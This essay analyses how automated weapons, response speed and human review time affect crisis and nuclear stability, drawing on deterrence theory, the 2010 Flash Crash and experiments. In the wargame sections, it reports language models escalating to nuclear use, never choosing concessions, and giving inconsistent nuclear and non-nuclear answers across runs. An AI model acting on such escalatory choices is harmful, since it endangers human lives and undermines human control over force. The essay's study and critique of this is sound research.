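In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two swarms of autonomous weapons, with no human in the loop, close to each other during a severe political crisis. A swarm that waits for the other to fire may be destroyed before it can respond, so its software has to evade or counter-attack within a split second of any sign of attack. That sign could be a sudden manoeuvre, a malfunction or a glint of sunlight that the software classifies as a rocket flame. People would have no time to check whether the attack was real, whereas in the Cold War's false alarms they had at least ten minutes of missile flight time to do so.

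Altmann and Sauer also expect autonomous weapons to make deliberate attacks more tempting. An attacker risks fewer of its own soldiers and less money, both of which lower a. A swarm that arrives from many directions at once is hard to stop, which raises b for whoever waits. Small drones could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes on which nuclear forces depend. Even if nobody expected such an attack to succeed, the possibility would make nuclear-armed states more nervous, which means a higher q.

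This is a forecast, and the evidence behind it was thin. The most advanced swarm available to cite was an American demonstration of 103 very small drones in October 2016. The claim about escalation covers only cases in which both sides have these weapons.

The low price of drones also complicates the argument. Suppose that starting a war does 60 units of harm and that losing the swarm adds only 5 more. The threshold for firing first is then 60/65, or about 92 per cent, because saving a cheap swarm does not justify starting a war. A government would recognise this, but if a control program's only goal is to preserve the swarm, the harm of the war is left out of the calculation and the threshold falls close to zero. The danger in Altmann and Sauer's scenario comes less from the speed of the drones than from handing the decision to software whose goal covers only the local fight.

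Faster response seems safer when a system is purely defensive. A ship that can shoot down incoming missiles has less to lose by waiting, so its b is lower. Larger-scale defences can make a first strike more attractive. If a state could destroy most of an opponent's missiles and then intercept the few that survived, its defences would lower a as well. Altmann and Sauer list missile defence among the Cold War developments that threatened stability between the nuclear powers.

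### Do secure states automate less?

Michael Horowitz, a co-author of *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, wrote about the same weapons in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which introduces a talk on the subject, identifies greater operational speed and less human control over choices in battle as features that could affect stability.

Speed and reduced human control can have opposite effects. Speed increases the disadvantage of going second, so it lowers the threshold for striking first. Less human control may strengthen deterrence, because a leader who has handed the decision to a machine cannot easily back out of a threat. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) draws on the 2019 article for this point, and also for the caveat that such a threat loses force if the opponent cannot tell whether the machine is switched on.

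*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) examines which states will automate dangerously. Horowitz predicts that the more confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to take risks with AI. If a state's submarines would survive a first strike anyway, it has little reason to adopt automation that offers a little more speed or endurance but is less reliable.

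Horowitz offers some suggestive examples to support the prediction, though he says it has not yet been tested empirically. Senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system, and the US Air Force planned its new B-21 bomber to carry a crew, partly because it may carry nuclear weapons. Russia, by contrast, has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo whose existence some analysts doubt.

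Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its sense of conventional weakness, which might lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This motive is different from doubt about whether its nuclear forces would survive, so a state could be sure of its second strike and still take risks with automation.

A secure state may also automate because it trusts the software too much. In Horowitz's account, people often overrate a new technology at first, then underrate it, and only later judge it correctly. During the first period, a state with excellent submarines could hand early warning to an unreliable program because it believed the program worked. He also sees a risk in the second period, when officers may ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm.

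Better tracking could weaken leaders' confidence that their missiles and submarines would survive a first strike. Drones might track the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and seabed sensors might detect submarines in narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz doubts that this will work soon, because a truck can move between the time a drone sees it and the time a missile arrives, and watching even the known chokepoints would take a very large number of sensors. He is probably right about the engineering, but his theory concerns what leaders believe, and a government may lose confidence in its submarines well before anyone can find them.

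Conventional war could produce the same fear. If AI makes conventional fighting much faster, leaders may worry that they will lose before they can consider using nuclear weapons, and so adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to launch. Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional war has gone badly. He concedes that this answer is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command networks, since an attack on one force's network is then also an attack on the other's.

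Even if the prediction is right, vulnerable states are a concern. Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as countries that might find automation relatively tempting. If they did automate, their opponents would face a higher q, no matter how secure the opponents' own forces were.

### The case for a fast reply

So far, speed has mostly helped the attacker. But faster response could also deter a first strike, because an attacker gains from striking first only if the victim fails to respond. A response that is both fast and certain would remove that gain.

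Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin took this argument further than most in a 2019 article that Schwartz and Horowitz discuss. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond, so an attacker might hope to destroy the American command network before the president can give an order. That hope could encourage a first strike, and an automated system that retaliates without the president would remove it. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States may need such a system, though few other scholars agree.

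Critics tend to overlook the second part of the argument, which is that leaders who know retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. A machine that guarantees a second strike could therefore give people more time to decide. This also complicates Horowitz's prediction, because a state might automate to gain confidence in its second strike.

The best experimental evidence that fast replies discourage betrayal comes from economics. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each game lasted 60 seconds, and players earned points throughout. In one version, players could change their choice at any time. In another, they could change it only every 7.5 seconds. In a third, they chose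 once for the whole minute.

The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most of the continuous games, less than half that with eight periods, and close to zero with a single choice. Friedman and Oprea then varied the length of the periods. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the periods got shorter, and with one-second periods it came close to the continuous level.

This is largely because a faster reply leaves less to gain from betrayal. Suppose, for illustration, that a betrayer gains 4 points a second until the other player can answer. The most a player can gain from an unanswered betrayal is then 240 points in the one-choice game, 30 points with eight periods, and 4 points with one-second periods.

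The players had advantages that governments often lack. They could see each other's choices accurately, and a betrayed player lost some points but could still retaliate. Either player could return to cooperation a moment later. A nuclear first strike differs most in that it is meant to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. The result applies better to smaller moves that a rival can match and then undo, such as raising an alert level or sending out a patrol.

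Two sides can also match each other's moves more easily than they can undo them. Schelling pointed out that if both sides go on emergency alert, each deters the other, but each is also well placed to attack if the other stands down first. He thought governments should work out in advance how to stand down together.

### A fast reply to a bad signal

The experiment left out noise. If a player sees a betrayal that did not happen, a fast reply punishes an innocent partner, who may then retaliate.

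*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes to a repeated partnership: making the partners care more about the future, shortening the period for which each action is fixed, and reporting information sooner. All three changes are equivalent if the partners can observe each other perfectly. If they observe each other imperfectly, caring more about the future still helps cooperation, but shorter periods and faster reports always reduce the possibilities for cooperation when the partners already care a great deal about the future.

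This example illustrates why patience can help so much, but it is not the paper's proof. Suppose that a sensor reports a violation 10 per cent of the time when the partner is behaving well and 60 per cent of the time when it is cheating, and that the reports are independent. The partners could punish after any bad report, or collect five reports and punish only if at least three are bad.

| Rule over five reports | Punishes an honest partner | Catches a cheat |
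|---|---|---|
| React to every bad report | 41% | 99% |
| Wait for five, react if three or more are bad | 0.9% | 68% |

The fast rule catches almost every cheat, but it also punishes an honest partner about two times in five. The slow rule misses roughly a third of cheats but almost never punishes an honest partner. If each mistaken punishment can start a round of retaliation, the slow rule is likely to keep the peace better.

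Pearce and colleagues' result does not contradict the experiment, where observation was perfect. They found that in that case a shorter period has the same effect as more concern for the future. Their result best fits cyber operations and border incidents, where rivals meet repeatedly and seldom know for certain who did what. It does not apply directly to a nuclear exchange, because one mistaken launch might end everything, while a partnership that goes on for years can survive some mistaken punishments. The penalty for acting on noise is therefore far higher than in the model, which strengthens the case for waiting.

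### Perimeter, or "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union came closest to building the machine that Lowther and McGiffin had in mind. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, someone had to switch it on first. If it then detected an explosion, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. In Horowitz's account, it also fired rockets that transmitted the launch order to other commanders.

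It is uncertain how much of this ever worked. Horowitz says accounts differ on how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. Schwartz and Horowitz treat the deployment as fact and call the system semi-autonomous because a person in the bunker still made the final decision.

On these descriptions, Perimeter was slow, though people often cite it as the extreme case of war at machine speed. It did nothing until a warhead had exploded and the leadership had gone silent. It was meant to make retaliation certain, and an attacker who expects certain retaliation gains little if it arrives in five hours instead of five minutes. The explosions were also a much better signal than a radar track, because a flock of birds or a training tape can cause a false warning but not a nuclear explosion.

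### Would a threat from a machine work?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people take an automated nuclear threat more seriously than one a human would carry out. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignores the warning. In some versions of this threat, Putin would give the order himself. In others, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

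The study ran three times. The first run, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament, who all read both kinds of explicit threat.

In the first study, participants rated the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12.3 percentage points higher when the launch was automated. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent under the ordinary one. In the second study, participants again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

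The members of Parliament responded differently. They put the chance of a nuclear launch at about the same level under the automated threat (39.1 per cent) and the ordinary one (38.5 per cent), but they were slightly less willing to cross the line under the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

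These findings give the deterrence argument only modest support. The strongest wording produced the largest effects, and the people most like real decision-makers showed the smallest effects. The scenario also removed any doubt about whether the machine was on, and real governments would find that very hard to do. The threat in the scenario protected a conquest, which shows that a machine that makes threats more believable would help an aggressor keep what it has taken as readily as it would help a victim deter an attack.

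The first study also found that members of the public put the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 percentage points higher when the system was automated. This bears directly on the a/b threshold, because an accidental launch is part of q, the chance that an attack is coming whatever one does. Automation that discourages an opponent from attacking can therefore also give that opponent more reason to strike first. The members of Parliament showed no significant increase in this fear, and Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask anyone about striking first, so the study cannot show which effect is stronger.

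### Signals and survival

A faster response makes war less likely only if the deliberate attacks it prevents outnumber the mistaken ones it causes. The number it prevents depends mainly on whether the forces would survive a first strike without it, while the number it causes depends mainly on the signal that triggers it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state's forces are vulnerable and its opponent would attack deliberately in 10 per cent of crises. A fast automatic reply cuts this to 2 per cent. If false signals set off the system in 1 per cent of crises, the total risk of an attack by either side falls from 10 per cent to about 3. If they set it off in 15 per cent, the total rises to about 17. If the forces are instead secure, so that the opponent would attack in only 1 per cent of crises with or without the fast reply, even the more reliable system doubles the risk.

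According to Schelling, a state can spend money on better warning or on missiles that would survive an attack even without warning. Both deter an attack, but relying on warning leaves leaders with an awful choice every time the alarm sounds.

The NORAD record suggests that warnings of an attack would have been an unreliable trigger for automatic launch. A system that launched at every threat assessment conference would have launched by mistake six times between 1977 and 1983, and it would have had to prevent more than six deliberate Soviet attacks to be worth having. A system that worked as people describe Perimeter would not have responded to any of these false alarms, because nothing had exploded.

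## What happens when two automated systems respond to each other?

If both sides in a crisis have automated response systems, each side's response can trigger the other's. The two systems then form an action–reaction loop, in which the responses may escalate or die out before anyone has time to influence them.

### Seventeen times the fighting in five minutes

Suppose that each full exchange, meaning one side's action and the other's reaction, multiplies the intensity of a clash by a factor g. Intensity can be anything countable, such as shots fired or computers attacked. If an exchange takes a cycle time c, then after time t the intensity, as a multiple of its starting level, is

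intensity = g^(t/c)

The table shows the result after five minutes, with illustrative numbers.

| g | Cycles of 10 seconds | Cycles of 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.6 |

With g = 1.1, each exchange is only 10% more intense than the last, an increase that an officer watching a screen might not notice. But five minutes is long enough for 30 ten-second exchanges, which make the fighting about 17 times as intense. Only five one-minute exchanges fit into the same time, and they make it about 1.6 times as intense. With g = 0.9, the clash dies out, and it does so sooner if the exchanges are short.

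So faster responses make the same clash play out sooner, but speed alone does not make it escalate. In practice, speed probably also raises g, because a system that must respond within seconds has less evidence about what it is responding to.

The formula describes the start of a clash better than its end. Real fighting cannot grow without limit, because weapons run out. It also escalates in distinct steps, such as from jamming a ship's radar to sinking the ship, rather than by 10 per cent at a time.

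### What sets g

Both sides contribute to g, the factor by which a full exchange multiplies the intensity of the clash. If one system answers every action with 1.3 times as much force and the other answers with 0.7 times as much, g is 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the clash fades even though one side escalates at every turn. If the milder system answers with 0.8 times as much instead, g is 1.04 and the clash grows. Neither side can work out g alone, because it depends partly on the opponent's settings, which the opponent has good reason to keep secret.

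Rules of engagement, the orders that define when and how a military may use force, determine the intended part of each side's response. A rule to return fire shot for shot gives a factor of 1, while a rule to keep firing until the threat stops could give a much higher factor.

Sensor errors can cause escalation that neither side intended, even when both systems follow their rules. Suppose both sides program their systems to match the other's actions exactly, but one side's sensors overstate what they detect by 10 per cent. Then g is 1.1, and five minutes of ten-second cycles produce the 17-fold increase in the table. If both sides' sensors overstate by 10 per cent, g is 1.21 and the increase is about 300-fold.

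Defensive moves are especially easy to misread. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* draws on crisis exercises that the Washington think tank ran in 2023. Players wanted to send more reconnaissance forces to see what their rival was doing, but recognised that the rival's automated warning system might be unable to distinguish a show of resolve from a deliberate escalation.

A loop also continues if the systems have no moves that reduce the fighting. If a program can only match or exceed what it detects, its factor cannot fall below 1. Even if a program can de-escalate, the opponent's software has to recognise that it is doing so. A ship that stops firing to de-escalate, for example, looks much like one that is reloading. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the research institute RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those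 meant to de-escalate.

### Six minutes on Wall Street

A "flash war" is a war that starts or spreads through a loop of automated responses before anyone can step in. People usually compare it to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within an afternoon.

The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. On a day when prices were already falling, a firm set an algorithm to sell 75,000 of these contracts to protect itself against further losses. According to regulators' findings quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the algorithm had sold about 35,000 of them by 2:45 p.m., for roughly $1.9 billion. Over those minutes, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts in total, while investors adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash,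 say regulators* reported that this selling was 13 times, and this buying 10 times, the level in the same period on the previous three days.

High-frequency trading algorithms, which normally buy and sell all day for tiny profits, made the fall worse by withdrawing from the market together (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*). With fewer buyers left, each sale moved the price further, which gave the remaining algorithms more reason to withdraw. This is a loop with g above 1. It began with a real signal, unlike the false alarms at NORAD, because the firm did want to sell.

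At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. Slides from the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, date the start of the rebound to this pause. The exchange itself (CME Group, 2010) said the pause brought buyers back by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders.

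The five-second pause worked only because it gave buyers a moment to come back, so that the same selling no longer pushed the price down. In the terms of the loop, it brought g below 1. Five seconds was far too short for a group of people to confer, and the original cause was still present, since the big seller's algorithm went on selling into the rising market until 2:51.

CME's pause was also only a partial success. FOW reported that a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45, this time in individual shares, which the pause did not cover. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second pause had worked well on the day but warned that it might be too short after a big news event.

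### No exchange between enemies

CME could stop every buyer and seller of the E-Mini at the same instant because all their orders passed through its computers. The safeguard reacted to a price that everyone could see. The pause didn't put any trader at a disadvantage to competitors, since nobody could trade.

Hostile states have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt automated activity on both sides. If one state pauses alone, its opponent can attack without being fired on. The two sides also rely on different sensors, so they could disagree about whether the fighting had reached the level at which both should stop.

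A state can design its system to cease fire after a set number of exchanges. This ends the loop if the opponent's system is only reacting, but if the opponent intends to keep fighting, the state will have switched off its own defences during an attack.

The buyers who ended the crash have no close equivalent in war either. A low price attracts people who profit by buying, and their buying stops the fall, but few outsiders profit by intervening between two navies. Financial losses are also easier to undo than military ones, which can include the deaths of a ship's crew. After the crash, CME Group recommended uniform rules for cancelling trades at clearly mistaken prices.

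The crash is therefore good evidence that simple programs reacting to each other can produce an outcome none of their owners wanted, but it gives little reason to think that a safeguard would stop the same thing in a war.

### The rush for the exit

Danielsson and Uthemann's model, revised in 2025, shows how speed can create a motive to act before others do. Each investor either stays in a market or runs, by selling up or withdrawing money. An investor who stays pays k and receives v only if there is no crisis, so they either gain v − k or lose k. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses anything. A crisis occurs if more investors run than the market can withstand.

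AI systems make up a share μ of the investors, and they always get out when they run. People get out only with probability x, because their orders take longer, and otherwise they end up as if they had stayed. Each investor has a slightly different estimate of the market's strength and runs if that estimate is too low. A crisis then occurs whenever the market's true strength is below

θ* = (k/v)[(1 − μ)x + μ]

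Strength here means the share of investors whose departure the market could survive. (Danielsson and Uthemann write c, b and p where this formula has k, v and x.)

With illustrative values of k/v = 0.5 and x = 0.6, a crisis occurs when strength is below 30 per cent if every investor is a person, 40 per cent if half are machines, and 50 per cent if all are machines. A market strong enough to survive losing 35 per cent of its investors is therefore safe if they are all people but collapses if half are machines. Machines raise the threshold because an investor who is certain to get out does more damage to those who remain, which gives everyone a stronger reason to leave early.

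Danielsson and Uthemann attribute this to machines being faster than people. In the formula, however, the market is most fragile when no slower investors remain. It becomes more fragile as more investors manage to leave, so slow orders protect it by keeping some of them in.

The motive to move first has a counterpart in the a/b threshold for a first strike, but much of the rest does not apply to war. An investor who gets out is safe whatever the market does next, while a state that strikes first is still in the war it started. The closest military equivalent to running is withdrawing forces, which would normally calm a crisis. The formula also assumes many investors, each too small to affect the outcome alone, while a military crisis may have only two sides.

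The remedies proposed for financial markets depend on an institution that two sides at war would lack. Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to commit in advance to lending automatically once prices fall by a set amount, so that AI systems have no reason to coordinate on a deeper fall. They are less confident about trading halts, because adaptive AI could anticipate a halt and work around it through other markets. An adaptive weapon system might similarly learn to exploit an opponent's cut-off.

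### Wargames with machines

RAND's 2020 study included a wargame in which players had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. If giving a machine more autonomy signals resolve, leaders may deliberately shorten the cycle time just as a crisis gets worse.

RAND called its report exploratory. A single wargame can show that a path to escalation exists, but not how often real crises would follow it.

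*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used no human players. Three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action did not have to match the announcement.

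The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models could not see. Nuclear signalling begins at 125 on this scale, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850. All-out nuclear war scores 1,000.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at around 850 in both kinds of game. It won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a deadline. Half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of that deadline.

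The games did not test whether haste makes these models aggressive. The deadline was a known last turn, and it did not give the models less time to think. It resembles a closing warning window more than a short decision time, because a losing side knows that its loss will soon be permanent. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios themselves. The scenarios with deadlines included fear of a first strike and the possible fall of a regime, which might have produced more extreme choices anyway.

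The games fit the idea that g depends on the pair. In one alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini climbed to 850 in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 in 19 turns, and two copies of GPT-5.2 never went above 125 in 40 turns. These are single games, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, testing GPT-5.2 against itself would have been very misleading about how it might fare against Claude.

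Eight of the available actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. After one side made a nuclear-level move, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. The models had access to the results of all earlier turns, so they had plenty of evidence that restraint lost territory. Escalation sometimes brings gains in real crises too, but no rule guarantees them every time.

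The game also included accidents, which pushed some nuclear-level moves up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and three moves ended up as all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once. According to the main text, the other two were moves by GPT-5.2 at 725 and 950 that accidents raised to 1,000, although some footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice. If the main text is right, an accident can lead to all-out war even when a program never chooses it.

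### 380,000 answers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected far more data on a much simpler task. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model chose between not escalating and threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

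The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Each model used nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. By contrast, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often. This effect is real but small compared with the jump from 175 to 900 in Payne's games. The pressure differed between the two studies, so the comparison cannot establish why the jump was larger. Much of it may have come from the run of moves and countermoves, which a single question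 cannot reproduce.

The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of these prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. If fielded systems varied like this, g would change from one exchange to the next in the loop.

Suppose, for illustration, that each exchange multiplies the intensity of a clash by either 1.3 or 0.8, with equal probability. After 30 exchanges, the typical clash is 1.8 times as intense as when it began. About three in ten clashes are less intense than when they began, while one in ten has grown more than tenfold. A state could test its system many times, see mostly mild results, and still face a more than tenfold escalation in its first real crisis.

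Older experiments showed similar instability. In Rivera and colleagues' 2024 wargames, which used invented nations and now-obsolete models, most models escalated. Jensen and colleagues describe the jumps in escalation as sudden and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they ended in nuclear use. The cause is still unclear. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) answer "We Don't Know" after running a wargame with AI players as two nuclear-armed rivals in a border dispute.

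A navy cannot use any of these experiments to predict how its ship defences will behave. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may act differently from the plain versions they tested. The results apply even less to a weapon that responds in seconds. A ship's gun that works by fixed rules does not reason about its credibility, and its mistakes are more likely to involve a bird or a bad radar return. A turn in Payne's game also has no fixed length in seconds, so the games cannot be used to estimate c or to judge whether a person would have had time to intervene.

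The experiments are more useful as a warning about testing. A system that looks restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another, and testing one side's system alone cannot determine g, because g also depends on the opponent's system.

### Has it ever happened?

CSIS objects that warnings about AI and escalation rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody had properly tested them. It tried to do so in its 2023 exercises. Twenty-nine players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, represented a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and for the other those capabilities were unknown. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24.

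The two groups' choices did not differ statistically significantly, and more than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures. CSIS took this as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory.

The exercise was too limited to support that conclusion. With 29 players, even a fairly large difference could fail to reach statistical significance. It tested what people do when they know or don't know about a rival's AI, and people made all the choices. CSIS had scripted the rival to escalate whatever the players did, so there was no feedback loop to observe.

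The broader complaint is still reasonable. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype about military AI's effect on deterrence, especially among people who work in AI. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that automated weapons do cause escalation, but it concedes that several earlier works lacked real examples and tries to supply them.

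In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Forge attributes the misidentification of the airliner to the ship's automated Aegis system, but the crew decided to fire. Iran's leaders treated the attack as deliberate, which shows how one side's error can look like aggression to the other. However, no automated system on the Iranian side fired back.

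An exchange between Israel, Iran and Syria in February 2018 looks more like a loop. An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. During the raid, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. Each step was more violent than the one before, so g was above 1, but Israel's leaders decided on the retaliation themselves. The case suggests that automated weapons can start a loop that people then continue, and it shows that a loop can escalate without automated systems on both sides.

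None of The Forge's cases involves two automated systems responding to each other, so the sceptics are right about the record so far. But the record is short, and RAND lists "our relative inexperience" with autonomous systems among the reasons for concern. Such systems cannot respond to each other in a loop until rivals operate them within reach of each other.

The cases also suggest that uncrewed weapons may lower g. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike in return but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate, and the United States used cyber attacks instead. The Forge counts this as escalation, since Iran had probably expected no serious response to the loss of a drone. But the response would probably have been harsher if Iran had killed a crew. Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames,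 which The Forge summarises, support this, as players retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. Drones may therefore lead to more clashes, because attacking or losing one seems less serious, while making each clash less likely to grow. People show this restraint because they know that nobody has died. An automated system would do the same only if its designers had written rules that treat drones and crewed aircraft differently.

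## How much can a human reviewer catch in seconds or minutes?

A reviewer can stop a mistaken response, or break a loop of automated ones, only by noticing that the machine is wrong. Let q(R) be the share of wrong machine recommendations that a reviewer stops in a review of length R. (In the first-strike threshold, plain q meant the chance of an attack.) If a system makes 20 wrong recommendations and the reviewer stops 15 of them, q(R) is 75 per cent.

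The margin M measures only whether a review fits into the decision time. A 6-minute review with 9 minutes to spare is still worthless if q is zero after six minutes. And q doesn't account for reviewers overruling a machine that was right, which can also kill people.

### What the reviewer has to do

Psychologists divide situational awareness into three levels. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the American policy group ARI, applies them to weapons. An operator first perceives what is there, then understands what it means as a whole, and then predicts how it will develop. Each level depends on the one before. A radar operator might see a contact at 3,000 metres, understand from its steady climb that it has recently taken off, and predict that it will pass high above the ship.

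ARI describes a hypothetical naval intelligence officer whose system reports, with 94 per cent confidence, that a fast attack boat is closing on her carrier group. She approves the strike after reading the score, with no time to ask whether the radio signal that the software matched to the boat comes from it, or whether the training data included that type of hull from that angle.

Like Petrov, she would need evidence from outside her screen to answer either question. This could be the raw signals data or a report from a pilot who can see the boat.

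Suppose that 60 of every 100 wrong recommendations come from wrong data and 40 from faulty processing of good data. A reviewer who sees only the machine's data can find the 40 by working through it carefully, but will usually repeat the machine's mistake in the other 60 unless the result itself looks odd. So q cannot rise much above 40 per cent, however long the review lasts.

### Three seconds and seven

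Because there is little research on weapons crews in this position, ARI borrows from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. According to its summary, drivers with less than about three seconds cannot build even minimal awareness of the traffic. Their understanding improves noticeably up to about seven seconds and only slowly after that. ARI uses this range to argue for a five-second minimum.

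Three seconds is a plausible lower limit on the time needed to perceive anything, but the driving figures are probably too optimistic as a guide to q. A driver who looks up can see the road directly, without relying on the car's software. The driver also doesn't have to work out whether the software has failed, because the car is already handing over control. A weapons reviewer gets a recommendation from a system that appears to be working, and often has no independent view of the scene. The levelling-off after seven seconds may only mean that drivers have by then learned most of what they can from looking at the road.

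ARI bases its upper limit on combat identification research, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it much harder to tell friend from foe. That finding is about outdated position data, so it gives no reason to think that ten seconds of thought does harm while the display keeps updating.

### Cadets, civilians and aircraft silhouettes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

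*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. That experiment had linked automation bias to how much people knew about AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overrate their knowledge.

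Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

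The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer. Members of the public switched their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of all trials with an AI adviser, and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. When only the trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

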